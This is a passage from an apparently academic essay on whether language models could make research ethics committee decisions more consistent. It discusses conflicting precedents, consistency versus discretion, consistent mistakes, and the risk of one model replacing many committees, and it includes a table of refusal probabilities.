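Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that auditors regularly compare the model's recommendations with the board's final verdicts, and that the developer use the differences to improve the model. They also warn that board members may start to defer to the model. If that happened, the recommendations and verdicts would match more often, and the audit would look better even if the board's decisions had become worse. A safer audit would have the board reach some of its verdicts before seeing the model's recommendation.

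### Choosing between conflicting precedents

A larger problem is that past decisions contradict one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on the verdicts of all twelve WHEAT committees, and a researcher then submits a similar trial with opt-out consent. If the model has learned accurately from the verdicts, it will estimate a 75% chance of approval. If it always gives the more probable verdict, it will approve every such trial, and the three committees' objections will have no effect. If it instead approves 75% of the time, it will preserve the inconsistency it was supposed to remove.

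Searching past cases doesn't make a model consistent, because the database would contain approvals and refusals of the same trial, and the model could cite either as precedent. Following the majority on each issue isn't safe either, because majority views on linked questions can contradict each other.

Training a model on one board's decisions avoids conflicts between boards but not conflicts within that board's own record. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that boards periodically summarise the cases they have decided, so that a change of members does not change the outcome. It cites the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which has used this approach for access to medical records in England and Wales. Boards can also use the summaries to check whether their earlier judgments were ethically justifiable before anyone treats them as precedent.

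Some precedents may be out of date. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in areas that were changing constantly, such as AIDS research at the time. A model that consistently followed decisions from ten years earlier could have badly misjudged what patients would accept. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that a model may also learn prejudices from a board's old records, such as a tendency to overlook certain groups.

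Someone therefore has to decide which boards and years to include, and how much more weight to give recent decisions than old ones. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes how automation can shift discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the system and choose its data. In ethics review, a developer could settle the dispute over opt-out consent by leaving three files out of the training set, before any applicant could argue the point. A board that adopts such a model should at least know which conflicting precedents the developer found and how the developer chose between them.

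### The decision-maker's dilemma

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) describe a dilemma between consistent algorithms and flexible discretion. They choose discretion, accepting that boards will be less consistent, because an algorithm would leave out many morally relevant factors. They also discuss safeguards that could make boards more consistent without removing discretion.

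The dilemma is convincing if the algorithm is a short rule written in advance. A checklist of ten yes-or-no questions can sort applications into at most 1,024 groups, and it has to give every application in a group the same verdict. If nobody thought to include a question about prisoners, a study that recruits prisoners gets the same verdict as an otherwise identical study that doesn't.

A language model can read the whole file, including details that nobody anticipated, and still give nearly the same answer every time. It therefore doesn't have to ignore relevant factors to be consistent when it judges the same case repeatedly. To that extent, the dilemma between consistency and flexibility doesn't apply to models.

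The dilemma does apply to like-case consistency. A checklist with no question about writing style can't favor an elegant application over a clumsy one. A model that can respond to anything in the file may also respond to style. Its developer gives up the guarantee that like cases will be treated alike, and testers can replace that guarantee only with evidence from matched pairs, which can't cover every irrelevant difference.

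Some relevant factors also never reach the file. A researcher may settle a concern in two minutes at the meeting, or a member may know that a clinic is too short-staffed to run the study safely. Kolstoe writes in The Conversation that it is currently hard to see how anyone could feed a hospital committee's experience with patients and its grasp of local norms into an algorithm. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that people can add missing local information to the model's database. That works only if somebody notices that the information is missing, which may take a member with local knowledge.

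Trace and Kolstoe sensibly accept that ethics review "cannot be reduced to an algorithm", but deny that this permits boards to be inconsistent in their requirements or final opinions. A board can use its discretion to reach different verdicts on two studies if it can name the fact or argument that explains the difference. A model should have to meet the same condition. Since a model can easily be run again on the same case, there is no good reason to accept a different verdict when nothing in the case has changed.

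### Consistent mistakes

High repeat consistency alone is weak evidence that a model judges well. A program that always answers "provisional" is useless, yet it would be perfectly consistent and pass every like-case test. A tester could catch it only by changing relevant facts or comparing it with other judges. In the 60-dilemma audit, Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, even though it was the model that most often disagreed with all the others.

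Consistent mistakes can also be harder to correct than random ones. If a model is wrong at random in 20% of runs on every case, taking the majority verdict of fifteen runs would make it right more than 99% of the time. A second model that is wrong on every run in 20% of cases would score much higher on repeat consistency, but rerunning it would not correct its errors. The same error would also affect every similar application until somebody outside the system noticed.

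### One model in place of many boards

Creel and Hellman argue that the main danger of arbitrary decisions is their scale. One employer with a foolish rule does limited harm because the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, but if all employers use the same software, they all reject the same people. Creel and Hellman call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan" and argue that shutting someone out of so many opportunities needs a justification, whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

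A researcher who sends the WHEAT trial to one of the twelve committees at random has a 25% chance of refusal. If one model served all of them and always gave the same answer, either every committee would refuse the trial or none would. The table shows what would happen to a series of similar trials, assuming that committees divide over each one as they did over WHEAT.

| Who decides | Chance of refusal for one trial | Chance that two like trials get different verdicts | Chance that twelve like trials all get the same verdict |
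|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen committee each time | 25% | 37.5% | 3% |
| One model that approves opt-out consent | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One model that rejects opt-out consent | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One model that refuses at random, one time in four | 25% | 37.5% | 3% |

The consistent models are fairer to applicants, since a study's approval no longer depends on luck. But one developer's answer to a disputed question would apply to every trial of this kind. If the model rejected opt-out consent, researchers could not use it anywhere the model replaced a board, and if the model approved it, there would be no committee left to protect parents who would rather be asked first.

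Unlike in hiring, the researcher on a UK trial faces a single decision with or without the model, because the trial already needs only one committee's approval. But a shared model could exclude a whole method of research, and it would remove the chance of a second opinion. If the rules had allowed the researchers to try again elsewhere after any one of the refusals, nine of the other eleven committees would have approved WHEAT.

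Disagreement between committees is also useful evidence. Committees split over opt-out consent, which led Gale and colleagues to conclude that committees needed guidance on it. A single model would have returned the same verdict twelve times, so its verdicts would not have shown that the question was open.

Creel and Hellman suggest using several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision. In their example, a company screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom ten are well qualified. Two programs each find nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. Using the same program everywhere would reject the same person every time, while switching between them gives both a chance without reducing accuracy.

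That remedy suits hiring better than ethics review. It spreads the harm of mistakes, but two identical trials could again get different verdicts because of a random draw. A board could instead run every application through several models and hold a full discussion whenever they disagree. The low agreement on research ethics in the 60-dilemma audit suggests that disagreements would be frequent, at least with the models tested there.

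However, Creel and Hellman warn that models from competing companies may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. For instance, image classifiers trained on one popular collection of photographs tend to rely on background textures, and can mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Models trained on the same committee minutes could all miss the same risk, and because they agreed, the application would not reach the people who might spot it. Boards would therefore also need to review a random sample of the applications on which every model agreed.
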